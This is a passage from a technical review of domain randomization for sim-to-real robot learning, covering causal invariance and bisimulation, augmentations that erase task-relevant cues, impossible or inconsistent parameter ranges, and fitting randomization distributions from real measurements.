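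*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) extended the idea to reinforcement learning. A block MDP is a Markov decision process in which the true state is hidden, but each observation can come from only one state. The paper covers families of block MDPs that share the same states, dynamics and rewards and differ only in how a state produces an observation, as when the same robot works in rooms with different wallpaper.

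Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same expected reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. Whatever the robot does, the differences between the two states never affect the task. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, changing the wallpaper in a dishwashing robot's kitchen produces a bisimilar state, but adding a dirty plate does not.

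They also prove that a policy's internal summary of the world can safely be limited to the variables that determine the reward, plus everything that influences those variables over time. In CartPole, a standard task where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. But the policy also needs their velocities, which determine where the cart and pole will be a moment later. A designer who checked only whether a variable appears in the reward would wrongly class velocity as a nuisance.

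In one experiment, they trained a model to predict the motion of a simulated running cheetah from images with two background colours, then tested it on two new ones. Their method, which separates what the environments share from what differs, predicted better on the new backgrounds than a model trained on the pooled images. With only one training background, the method could not make this separation.

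### Domain randomization as intervention

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, apply this theory to domain randomization, using it to decide which interventions to make. They call changing the table's colour in the simulator a rendering intervention, and cropping or shifting the finished image a post-rendering intervention.

Their first theorem, on identifiability, assumes that the state consists of variables $X_1$ to $X_n$ and that the reward is a linear function of them with Gaussian noise. If training includes an intervention on every variable, the data are enough to identify the direct causes of the reward. This follows from work by Peters and colleagues.

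Robot rewards rarely have this linear form. The reward in Peng and colleagues' puck experiment, for example, is all-or-nothing. "Identifiable" also means only that some statistical procedure could find the causes, and training a network to maximize return is a different procedure. The theorem is a good argument for varying every candidate variable, but it does not guarantee that a policy trained this way will ignore the nuisance variables.

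Mozifian and colleagues call an intervention valid if it improves generalization. In their second theorem, the one a designer would most like to use, they claim that every intervention is valid if the altered task is bisimilar to the original. Their proof starts from the rule that an intervention is valid unless it acts on the outcome, which in reinforcement learning means the reward and the dynamics that lead to future reward. An intervention that produces a bisimilar task leaves both unchanged.

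The proof uses "valid" in two senses. For Peters and colleagues, an intervention that does not target the outcome preserves the invariance their method relies on, though it may not necessarily help learning. For example, repainting the wall behind the camera gives a bisimilar task but leaves the images unchanged, so the policy gains nothing. Mozifian and colleagues warn in their introduction that perturbing irrelevant factors can make real-world performance worse, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem.

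Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, prove a more careful version for linear Gaussian models. They study how augmentations that leave the true outcome unchanged affect the bias that hidden common causes introduce into a prediction. With unlimited data, such an augmentation never increases the bias, but it reduces the bias only if it perturbs features that carry the spurious link. On this account, bisimilarity shows that a variable is safe to randomize, but the designer needs some knowledge of the task to judge whether randomizing it will help.

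### What an invariance penalty adds

Mozifian and colleagues also tested whether randomization works better with an explicit penalty for treating equivalent images differently. Their method, IBIT, has an encoder that turns each observation into a list of numbers $z$. During training, the method compares pairs of observations and adjusts the encoder so that

$$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 \approx |r_i - r_j| + \gamma\, W(P_i, P_j),$$

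where $r_i$ is the predicted reward, $P_i$ is the predicted distribution over what comes next, and $W$ measures the distance between two such distributions. If two images show the same scene with different table colours, the right-hand side should be close to zero, so the encoder has to give them nearly the same numbers.

Randomization alone applies this pressure only indirectly. A large network could learn one rule for brown tables and another for white ones, do well on both, and have no sensible rule for green ones. The penalty discourages separate rules even when they earn full reward in training.

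A variant, IBIT-REx, also penalizes differences in prediction error between environments. Suppose one encoder has an error of 1 on brown tables and 3 on white ones, while another has 2.2 on both. Ordinary training selects the first, because its total error is 4 rather than 4.4. Adding the variance of the errors raises the first total to 5 and leaves the second at 4.4, so IBIT-REx selects the second encoder.

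The real-world test used policies trained in simulation to make a seven-jointed Jaco arm touch a target, with the background colour and the table's colour and texture randomized. The best policy from each method ran ten times on the real arm.

| Method | Invariance objective | Successes on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| IBIT | Bisimulation | 8 of 10 |
| IBIT-REx | Bisimulation and equal errors | 7 of 10 |
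| DrQ | None | 5 of 10 |

DrQ is an existing method that learns from augmented images, and here it used the same randomized scenes. Ten trials per method are too few to tell the three methods apart. If IBIT and DrQ were equally good and had 13 successes between them, a gap of three or more would occur about 35% of the time. The task also had a single goal, and the policy received the arm's joint angles along with the image. If the target never moved, a policy could in principle have reached it without using the camera.

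The simulations provide better evidence. Mozifian and colleagues trained each method ten times on several tasks with a simulated Sawyer or Jaco arm, then changed the scene to colours and textures absent from training. Policies trained without the invariance objective did well in the training scenes but failed in the new ones, while those trained with it mostly transferred. However, every method did poorly at opening a window, and the results were sensitive to the training settings.

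*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) offers similar evidence from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It reports that a method that shapes the model's internal representation lost less performance than comparable models when camera, lighting or background changed. Wang and Veitch are more sceptical about invariance methods in general, noting that none consistently beats ordinary training on realistic benchmarks and that enforcing the wrong kind of invariance can increase a model's dependence on spurious factors. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) adds that permanently discarding an input can remove information that other tasks need. A penalty is therefore a stronger commitment than a randomization range, and a designer should be more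 certain that the policy should ignore the variable before adding one.

### Friction and mass do not fit

Mozifian and colleagues include the mass of objects among the variables a designer might randomize. They also say a designer could use an extreme friction coefficient that is never seen in the real tasks. Yet elsewhere in the paper they restrict themselves to randomizations that change only how the state appears in the image.

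Mass and friction both fail their bisimilarity test. In the puck example, a push of strength 0.2 moves the puck 1 m on a floor with friction 0.2, but 33 cm on one with friction 0.6. The same action in the same position has different consequences, so the two floors are not bisimilar. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025) makes the difference explicit by writing the simulator's dynamics as $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \xi)$. Each value of $\xi$ gives a different decision process, whereas a new table colour would leave $p$ unchanged.

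A variable that fails the test can still be worth randomizing, because the theorem states only that bisimilar interventions are valid. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), the simulated excavator's success rate fell below 70% when it trained without randomized soil properties or without randomized obstacle properties, but only to about 80% without randomized camera parameters. The randomizations that mattered most were the ones that changed the dynamics, which fail the test. These comparisons tested transfer from one simulation to another, so they don't measure performance on a real excavator.

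The causal theory can treat friction as a variable to keep. If the designer includes friction in the hidden state, alongside the puck's position, Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that the policy's summary should retain it, because friction affects where the puck goes and therefore the reward. But a single image of a floor may not reveal its friction, which would violate the assumption that each observation comes from only one state. The policy would then need memory to work out the friction.

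*Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a widely used robot simulation framework, says that policies trained with randomized parameters, such as friction and mass, "acquire invariance to these parameters". The robot's success may be invariant to them, but invariance in the causal theory concerns the robot's actions. The causal account therefore explains visual randomization much better than dynamics randomization.

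### Why a pink table can help

Mozifian and colleagues conclude that variation need not be realistic as long as it affects something that also varies in the real world. In the formula for the robot arm, when colour and position are independent, any variance in $c$ makes $\beta = 0$ the best choice. Training on pink and green tables therefore teaches the arm to ignore colour just as well as training on oak and pine. Adding many realistic wood grains would not help a policy that relies on the direction of the light. *When Listening Becomes Easier* similarly states that more data reduces shortcuts "only when it introduces the relevant variation".

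Two colours would be enough for a linear policy, but a neural network may respond unpredictably to a colour far from all the training colours. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) studied a policy that had learned to rely on irrelevant objects in the scene. How much domain randomization helped depended on how close the randomized scenes were to the test scenes. The paper's alternative, Causal-ACT, searches for a causal graph that shows which parts of the observation matter. It did about as well as the best randomization with much less data. Replacing its graph with a random one cut the success rate from 0.82 to 0.48, so the gain depended on finding a good graph.

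Individual colours can therefore be unrealistic, but their overall range should include the real ones. Physical parameters allow less freedom. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that implausible or inconsistent combinations of them "can also teach the wrong invariances". Making a table pink doesn't change how the arm needs to move, but an impossible combination of mass and friction may reward movements that no real object requires.

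### One question for each variable

For each variable in a proposed scheme, the designer can ask whether changing it, with everything else in the scene held fixed, would change the right action. The right action is the motor command that someone with complete knowledge of the situation would choose, whatever the current policy does.

| Variable | Would the right action change? |
|---|---|
| Table colour | No |
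| Light direction | No |
| Camera position | No, but the policy may have to work out where the camera is |
| Table height | Yes, if the target moves up or down with the table |
| Object mass | Usually not while reaching for the object, but often while lifting it |
| Friction under a pushed object | Yes |

Camera position needs the qualification because of Zhang and colleagues' condition that an image can come from only one state. Moving the camera left makes the target appear further right. If the image also shows the robot's base, the policy can correct for the shift. If it shows only a bare table and the target, the same image could require two different reaches, and the policy can't learn which is right through any amount of randomization.

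The question also helps identify misleading labels. The excavator paper describes the obstacle's initial placement as task-irrelevant, but an excavator has to dig where the obstacle is. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) groups table height with camera position as "spatial" factors, although raising the table usually changes where the gripper should go and moving the camera does not.

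If the answer is no, the designer can draw the variable independently of everything else, include unrealistic values, and consider an invariance penalty, which forces the policy to act the same way at every value. The variable can also change partway through an episode, since it doesn't affect the physics. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, redrawing the background or camera pose at every frame instead of once per episode raised real-world success by roughly 3 to 8%. If the answer is yes, a range may still be worthwhile, but the policy needs a way to find out the variable's value, and an invariance penalty would train the wrong behavior.

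## When the randomized variable matters to the task

Mozifian and colleagues describe a robot arm that has to reach a red goal while an image augmentation changes the goal's colour. The arm is still rewarded for touching the object that was red in the simulator, but the policy sees that object as green. The arm can still reach for it if it is the only object on the table, but if there is a second object, the policy may be unable to tell which one earns the reward.

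The goal's colour is task-relevant by the causal test, but the augmentation treats it like the colour of the table, so the policy is trained to ignore something it needs. The designer has made a specification error in the training distribution. Checking the reward function won't reveal the error, because the reward is correct.

### How much hue jitter a sorting robot can tolerate

Suppose a robot sorts equal numbers of red and orange objects, identical except for colour, into two bins. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0 degrees and orange at 30. To imitate changes in lighting, the simulator shifts each object's hue by an independent random angle, drawn uniformly between $-w$ and $+w$.

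If $w$ is 10, red objects have hues from −10 to 10 and orange ones from 20 to 40. Any threshold between 10 and 20 sorts them perfectly. If $w$ is 30, the red hues run from −30 to 30 and the orange ones from 0 to 60. Half of all objects then have a hue between 0 and 30, where red and orange are equally common, so even the best possible sorter gets half of those wrong. Its error rate is ½ × ½ = 25%. For any $w$ from 15 to 165 degrees, the lowest possible error is

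$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{15}{w}\right).$$

| Hue jitter | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| ±10° | 0 |
| ±15° | 0 |
| ±20° | 12.5% |
| ±30° | 25% |
| ±60° | 37.5% |
| ±180° | 50% |

More training cannot reduce these errors, and neither can a larger network, because the image no longer contains the answer.

The effect on the real robot is harder to predict. At ±30 degrees, a sorter with its threshold at 15 has a 25% error rate in training and sorts unshifted objects perfectly. A sorter that calls everything from 0 to 30 degrees red also has a 25% error rate in training, but it puts a real orange object with a hue of 28 in the red bin every time. Both earn the same return, so training doesn't favor the first sorter over the second.

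The error is also easier to miss when one class is rare. If 90% of the objects are red, the best sorter at ±30 degrees labels everything in the overlap red. It sorts 95% of the objects correctly but misplaces half of the orange ones.

All of this assumes that each object's hue is shifted separately. Ilse and colleagues note that changing the hue of a whole image amounts to a rotation in colour space, which moves every hue by the same angle. A red and an orange object in the same image would stay 30 degrees apart, and the policy could sort them by comparing their hues. If an appendix lists only "hue, ±30°", readers can't tell whether the shift was applied per object or per image, and so whether the policy could still use colour.

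In the sorting example, randomization destroys a cue. A scheme can also randomize a parameter that the policy needs but can't observe or infer, include values that make the task impossible, or draw parameters independently and produce combinations that cannot exist. The designer has to tell these faults apart because they need different fixes.

### Policies that stop using colour

Designers sometimes discard colour on purpose. *RoboBERT* (2025), which presents a robot model that follows written instructions, states that edges, shapes and textures carry more task-relevant information than colour or illumination. It therefore applies random colour changes in training to reduce the model's reliance on colour. Because the paper states this assumption explicitly, a reader can see that it would be wrong for a robot that sorts by colour.

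*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) shows how completely a policy can learn to ignore colour. It tests vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and converts the camera images to greyscale at test time. The ordinary model's success rate fell to near zero. A model trained with simple augmentation to make it robust to lighting changes still succeeded in 89.8% of trials on one group of tasks.

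The benchmark rarely requires a robot to choose between identically shaped objects by colour, so the augmented model could discard colour without losing reward. The paper concludes that this model relied on shape and position instead, which would explain its apparently excellent robustness in the second result. The paper also tests colour-dependent tasks separately and proposes a training method called ChromaGuard, which is meant to withstand changes in light without losing the colour cue.

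### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found the same fault in image classifiers several years earlier, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built a classifier that can also run backwards. For each photo, it computes 1,000 class scores and a much longer list of numbers that it doesn't use to classify the photo. They combined the class scores from one photo with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photo, but the classifier gave it exactly the same scores as the first.

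The network did about as well as its contemporaries at ordinary classification, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, a large photo collection, against 28.7% for the widely used VGG19. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough features to predict the label but not for using the rest. A policy can therefore ignore a cue even if nobody randomizes it.

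Training for robustness can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes in an image's meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people assign an image to a different class. If a classifier labels the original image correctly and keeps that label for every change up to some larger $\varepsilon$, it must mislabel the altered image. For the sorting robot with a boundary halfway between red and orange, $\varepsilon^*$ is 15 degrees.

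Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used a classifier that provably stays correct on 87% of test images if no pixel changes by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They altered 100 digits with an algorithm and another 50 by hand, staying within that limit and trying to turn each into a different digit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits.

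The classifier gave the original label on 96% of the algorithm's images, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the classifier's label won't change even on images where it should.

Classifiers trained to withstand larger changes matched people's labels less often. Ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so digits halfway between a 3 and a 5 hardly occur. When Tramèr and colleagues added small random rotations and shifts, which don't change a digit's identity, the classifiers matched people's labels more often. It also became harder to train a classifier to withstand very large pixel changes, which is useful because the conflict then shows up during training.

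These results are about digits and photos, and a bound on pixel changes isn't a randomization range, so the percentages don't apply to domain randomization. The argument about $\varepsilon^*$ still applies to any range that includes values with different correct actions.

### Augmentations that hurt reinforcement learning

Some augmentations do harm without destroying a cue. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) tried eight image transformations on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. They trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on the full range of levels. The baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without augmentation.

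On three of the games, greyscale images and random filters made the policy much worse than plain PPO. Raileanu and colleagues traced the damage to how the augmentation entered the algorithm, so the result doesn't show that these games require colour. PPO learns from recorded actions and weights each one by the probability the current policy gives it, divided by the probability the policy gave it when the action was taken. Before any update, this ratio should be 1. Suppose the policy chose "left" with probability 0.8 on the colour image but gives it only 0.4 on the greyscale copy. The ratio is then 0.5 even though the policy hasn't changed, and the update is wrong.

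Their method, DrAC, computes the ratio from the original images and adds a separate penalty if the policy responds differently to the transformed ones. With the same greyscale and filter transformations, it matched or beat PPO on all three games. Domain randomization in a simulator avoids this particular fault because the policy chooses its actions from the randomized image.

The choice of transformation still made a large difference. The table gives average test scores across the 16 games, relative to PPO.

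| Method | Test score, PPO = 100 |
|---|---|
| DrAC with the best transformation for each game | 138.1 |
| DrAC with automatic selection | 139.7 |
| DrAC with a transformation picked at random each time | 103.4 |
| Rand-FM, an earlier method that applies random filters | 78.0 |

The first score is somewhat inflated, because Raileanu and colleagues identified the best transformations using the test levels. Rand-FM may have been at a disadvantage, since its settings came from just one of the games.

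The best transformation was hard to guess. Flipping an image swaps left and right, so it can reverse which action is correct, yet flipping worked best for one game. Automatic selection favours transformations that were followed by high recent returns and occasionally tries the others. This should steer it away from transformations that destroy a cue the training levels require, but it doesn't protect cues that only later tasks require.

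*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists both problems: strong augmentations can disrupt training, and augmentations unsuited to the task can interfere with learning critical features.

### A parameter the policy cannot find out

A policy that gets only one push at the puck cannot measure friction first, so even with a perfectly clear image it has to use a compromise push. How much performance it loses depends on how much the right push varies across the randomized friction range.

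A policy that ignores a variable relevant to its task can lose only a little performance, as a bicycle robot shows. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation with friction coefficients between 0.5 and 1.2. The policy has no memory. It receives the rear wheel's speed but not the robot's true forward speed, so it can't detect a slipping tyre by comparing the two.

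On a flat bend with a radius of 3 m, friction limits a bicycle's speed to $\sqrt{\mu g r}$, which is about 3.8 m/s for a friction coefficient of 0.5 and 5.9 m/s for 1.2. A policy that cannot tell these surfaces apart must take the bend at the lower speed to stay upright on both. In simulation, however, Jenelten and colleagues found that policies trained with and without randomization performed about equally well. They had tuned the robot for speeds of 3 to 5 m/s, so friction may seldom have limited its speed. The real robot averaged 3.26 m/s on a kilometre-long mountain bike trail.

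### Values that make the task impossible

Suppose a wheeled robot has to climb a 30-degree ramp and stop on it. Its wheels can hold the slope only if the friction coefficient is at least tan 30°, or about 0.58. If the simulator draws the coefficient uniformly from 0.5 to 1.2, about 11% of the training worlds are too slippery for any policy to succeed.

The impossible worlds can also spoil the policy's behavior in the others. Say the robot earns 1 for stopping on the ramp, loses 10 for sliding off, and gets 0 for staying at the bottom. If it can't tell how slippery the ramp is, the expected reward for climbing is

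$$0.89 \times 1 - 0.11 \times 10 = -0.21.$$

The best policy never climbs, although it could climb safely in 89% of its training environments. Raising the lower end of the range to 0.58 makes climbing worth 1. Values that make the task impossible are a particular problem for methods that search the ranges for hard cases, because those values produce the hardest cases.

### Combinations that cannot exist

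Randomized values can each be reasonable but unrealistic in combination. Static friction resists the start of sliding, and dynamic friction acts once an object is sliding. In the standard model of friction, the dynamic coefficient is never larger than the static one. If it were, a tyre would grip better after it began to skid, and a policy might learn to skid for the extra grip.

According to Jenelten and colleagues, the Isaac Lab simulation framework by default draws the static and dynamic friction coefficients independently, then lowers the dynamic one to equal the static one wherever it exceeds it. This removes the impossible pairs, but when both coefficients have the same range, it makes them equal in half of all draws. In those simulations, a tyre loses no grip when it starts to slide, which could train the policy to do too little to guard against skids.

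Jenelten and colleagues draw the dynamic friction coefficient first, then draw the static one from between that value and 1.2. They rejected drawing uniformly from all possible pairs because that would lower the average dynamic friction. The table gives the consequences of each scheme, calculated for their ranges of 0.5 to 1.2.

| Sampling scheme | Equal coefficients | Mean static friction | Mean dynamic friction | Static friction below 0.6 |
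|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, then clipping | 50% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 14% of worlds |
| Dynamic first, then static | 0 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1% of worlds |
| Uniform over the possible pairs | 0 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 2% of worlds |

Drawing the dynamic coefficient first removes the pile-up, but it makes the training surfaces grippier on average and nearly eliminates those with very low static friction. A designer who cares about slippery ground might prefer the pile-up. A table of ranges would list all three schemes as "static friction 0.5 to 1.2, dynamic friction 0.5 to 1.2".

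### How the error shows

The most visible sign is a success rate in simulation that levels off below 100% however long training continues. A difficult task can produce the same curve, so the designer should break the failures down by parameter value. The sorting robot fails only at hues between 0 and 30, and the robot on the ramp fails whenever friction is below 0.58.

A designer can use a second training run to tell whether a policy fails because it lacks information or because some values make the task impossible. In this run, the policy receives the suspect variable as an extra input, which is easy to provide in a simulator. If the sorter receives each object's hue shift, it can subtract the shift and sort perfectly. The other robot can use the friction value to avoid the slippery ramps, but it still can't stop on them.

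Automatic widening can also expose the error. Beyond ±15 degrees, the sorter starts to fail at the edges of the hue range, so ADR would stop widening the range there if its success threshold were high. A range can also stall because the network is too small or needs more training, so a stalled range is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish the cause.

Neither sign appears if the policy can do the training task without the cue. Suppose every red object in training is a cube and every orange one is a ball. The policy can sort by shape, so its success rate stays at 100% and ADR could widen the hue range to the whole colour wheel. On the real robot, the policy would then put orange cubes in the red bin.

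To catch this, the designer can change the variable that defines the goal, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the action changes. If an orange cube replaces a red one in the same position, the arm should move to the other bin. This test is stricter than converting the images to greyscale, because a policy that succeeds on greyscale images can manage without colour but might still use it when it is available.

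### Repairs

The simplest solution is to hold the variable constant, as Mozifian and colleagues did with the appearance of the arm and the target in their own experiments. But a policy trained on one exact shade of red may depend on that shade, which real lighting won't reproduce exactly. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026), which studies agricultural robots, found that augmenting the task-relevant part of the image was critical for suppressing reliance on spurious cues. Its method augments the relevant and irrelevant regions differently, but a person still chooses both the regions and the changes.

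Some variation in the target is therefore worth keeping if the range is narrow enough to keep the classes apart. For the sorting robot, the limit is ±15 degrees of hue, or ±12 if the camera has an error of up to 3 degrees. If real lighting shifts hues by up to 20 degrees, no range can both cover those shifts and keep red and orange separate. The designer then has to change the task, perhaps by replacing the orange objects with green ones. Red and green are 120 degrees apart, which allows shifts of up to ±60 degrees.

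*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) describes an automatic alternative called TLDA, which augments only the pixels that don't matter to the task. It judges how much a pixel matters by how strongly small changes to it affect the policy's decisions. This is slightly circular, because a policy that wrongly relies on the table's brightness will also respond strongly to changes in the table's pixels. TLDA might then leave those pixels unaugmented, even though the designer wants the policy to ignore the table's brightness.

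Ilse and colleagues argue that an augmentation can improve generalization even if it damages relevant features, as long as it removes more spurious influence than useful signal. Someone who has only existing photographs may have to accept that tradeoff, but a designer with a simulator usually doesn't.

Another repair is to give the policy the missing variable as an input, if the real robot can obtain it. The sorting robot could keep a card of known colour in view of its camera. The policy can then work out the lighting shift from the card and correct for it, but only if the simulator applies the same colour shift to the card and the objects.

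Finally, the designer can randomize the variable together with the goal. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks a goal colour, paints the target that colour, includes the colour in the policy's instructions, and rewards the arm for touching that object. The target can be any colour, and the policy learns to match it to the instructions. This works only if the training scenes also contain objects of clearly different colours, because with a single object on the table, the policy can ignore the instructions and still earn full reward.

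## Setting the first ranges from measurements

After deciding to randomize a variable, the designer must choose the end points of its range. The variable may need a range instead of a single value because its value is fixed but unknown, like the damping of a particular motor, or because it varies, like the friction of the floors in a building. Measurement affects these two cases in opposite ways.

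### Unknown values and varying values

Suppose one measurement of the motor's damping has a typical error of 10%, and the errors are independent. The average of 25 measurements then has a typical error of 2%, so the designer can make the range a fifth as wide. With enough measurements, the range could shrink almost to a single value.

Now suppose the friction of the floors is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, and the designer can measure each floor exactly. The range from the lowest to the highest of $n$ measured values covers on average $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of the true range, which is a width of 0.13 after two floors and 0.36 after 19. Measuring more floors widens this range, and the final range should be no narrower than 0.4 to 0.8, because the robot's next floor could have any friction between those values.

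Muratore and colleagues mention a Bayesian reading of domain randomization, in which the distribution over simulators represents uncertainty. This reading suits the motor better than the floors, which would differ from one another even if the designer knew everything about them.

Some parameters belong in both groups. A motor's damping is nearly constant during an afternoon of tests, but it can change as the bearings wear or when someone replaces the motor. A range fitted to one robot on one day doesn't account for either change, just as pushing one puck a hundred times doesn't show how a different puck will move. To cover such changes, the designer has to measure several motors, including some old ones, or add a margin based on other knowledge.

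### Margins set by hand

The simplest method is to take a value from a datasheet or calibration and add a margin on each side by judgement, as OpenAI did for many parameters of its robot hand. This involves no optimization and needs no real data beyond the calibration. However, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* that the real system is not guaranteed to lie inside ranges chosen this way.

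Muratore and colleagues offer some practical advice:

- Start with the few parameters known to matter, because the cost of estimating the average return over all the simulated worlds grows exponentially with their number.
- Include at least one parameter that is visible on screen, such as the size of an object, to check that the simulator really applies the values.
- Analyse the real sensor signals before choosing noise levels. Noise far below the precision of the robot's state estimates is pointless, while too much noise prevents learning.
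- Represent a mass by its logarithm, so that no draw can make it negative.

DrEureka (2024) uses a language model to propose ranges from physical priors, meaning general knowledge of which values are plausible. The model's training data presumably covers how friction differs between dry concrete and wet tile, so it may be useful for parameters that vary. It can't provide the damping of a particular motor unless someone measures it. Its proposals are therefore best treated like an engineer's first guess, to be narrowed by measurement where the value is fixed.

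### System identification and a narrow range

System identification replaces the guess with an estimate. The designer sends commands to the real robot, records how it moves, and looks for the simulator parameters that reproduce the recording most closely:

$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \left\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's state at time $t$, such as its joint angles and velocities. The result is a single value for each parameter. Under the usual assumptions of regression, the leftover errors also give an estimate of the uncertainty in each value. Muratore and colleagues note that the designer can turn this estimate into a normal distribution for randomization.

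Kovalev and colleagues applied system identification to a motor with a 210:1 gearbox. They recorded only the commanded positions and the joint's motion, without a torque sensor, and fitted three parameters: the stiffness and damping of the motor's controller, and the armature (the rotor's effective inertia at the joint). On recordings not used in the fit, the error in the simulated joint angle averaged 8.73 milliradians. The error for a neural network trained on torque measurements from a test stand was 14.20 milliradians, probably because most of those measurements came from steady motion.

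Repeating the fit 25 times from different random starting points gave a stiffness of 3.684 ± 0.013 N·m/rad. This ±0.35% spread measures how much the fitted value varies with the starting point, for one set of recordings from one motor. It doesn't include the differences between motors or the errors of a model with only three parameters, so it isn't a suitable randomization range.

When Kovalev and colleagues let the optimizer choose the torque freely at every time step, the error fell from 8.73 to 2.86 milliradians. Much of the original error therefore probably comes from motor behavior that no setting of the three parameters reproduces, and widening their ranges would not add that behavior to the model.

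Identification can still help a lot. Kovalev and colleagues trained two walking policies for a small humanoid, one with the simulator's default motor parameters and one with fitted values. In ten runs of 7 seconds each, the fitted version walked 1.64 m on average and the default version 1.12 m. The fitted version turned 27 degrees away from its initial heading, compared with 109 degrees for the default version. Neither policy was trained with domain randomization, so the experiment doesn't test whether a range around the fitted values would have helped further.

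According to Muratore and colleagues, Lowrey and co-authors (2018) carefully identified the parameters of a three-fingered robot, and the policy they trained on the resulting model worked on the real robot. Policies trained on a collection of varied models were more robust to modelling errors, which matches earlier results on a small humanoid.

### Fitting a distribution to real trajectories

Instead of estimating a value and choosing a width separately, a designer can fit the whole distribution $p(\xi)$ to real data.

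SimOpt, published by Chebotar and co-authors in 2019, trains a policy in simulation under the current distribution, runs it on the real robot, and compares the recorded observations with those from simulated worlds. It then shifts the distribution towards the worlds with the smallest mismatch and repeats the cycle, so it needs new robot data in every round. Muratore and colleagues warn that running unfinished policies on the robot is the most likely point of failure in methods of this type. According to Fickinger and colleagues, a related method, DROID, compares the simulation with a single human demonstration.

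BayesSim, published by Ramos and co-authors in the same year, uses recordings that need not come from the policy being trained. It simulates many trajectories with known parameters and trains a network to estimate the parameters from a trajectory. Given a real trajectory, the network outputs a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameter values that could have produced that trajectory.

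A posterior can also show which combinations of values fit the measurements. Suppose a robot drags a box at constant speed and measures the force, which depends only on friction times mass. If the product is 0.4 kg, a mass of 0.5 kg implies a friction coefficient of 0.8, and a mass of 2 kg implies 0.2. Sampling mass from 0.5 to 2 kg and friction from 0.2 to 0.8 independently can also produce a 2 kg box with friction 0.8, which takes four times the measured force to drag. A posterior can exclude this combination even though each value is plausible on its own.

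DROPO, published by Tiboni and co-authors in 2023, also uses existing recordings. It fits a normal distribution $p_\phi$, where $\phi$ consists of a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the spread. Each of the $N$ recorded transitions consists of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s_i'$. DROPO chooses $\phi$ to make these transitions as likely as possible:

$$\max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i)\right].$$

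Fickinger and colleagues report that it transferred better than DROID, BayesSim and uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

The three approaches treat real variation differently. Suppose a robot makes test pushes with the puck and converts each slide into a friction reading. In the simulator, these readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The table gives the standard deviation of friction that would be optimal under each objective with unlimited data.

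| Real readings | Smallest average mismatch | Posterior for one shared value | Highest likelihood under a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One floor, reading errors of 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many floors with a friction spread of 0.10, reading errors of 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| One floor, reading errors of 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The average mismatch between simulation and measurements is smallest when the friction range shrinks to the single best-fitting value, even if the floors differ. A method like SimOpt keeps some width in the range only because it limits each update or stops early. A Bayesian posterior has the same problem if the designer treats all the readings as evidence about one friction value, because data from many floors would then narrow it around an average.

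The likelihood in the last column does recover the real variation. It fits the total variance of the readings, so the fitted friction variance is that total minus the variance of the simulator's own noise. In the third row, however, the floor doesn't vary at all. The fitted variance there is $0.05^2 - 0.03^2 = 0.04^2$, which makes up for a simulator that underestimates the reading errors.

The formula can't distinguish varying floors from inaccurate readings, because it treats every transition as a separate draw even when several pushes took place on the same floor. The designer can tell them apart by repeating the push several times on each floor. If readings from a single floor vary as much as readings from different floors, most of the spread is measurement error.

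### Guarantees for offline fitting

Fickinger and colleagues use the term offline domain randomization for methods that fit the distribution to a fixed set of real recordings before training the policy. They analyse DROPO's likelihood objective and prove that, under certain assumptions, the fitted distribution converges to the real parameters:

- The real system belongs to the simulator class, so some parameter vector $\xi^*$ reproduces it exactly.
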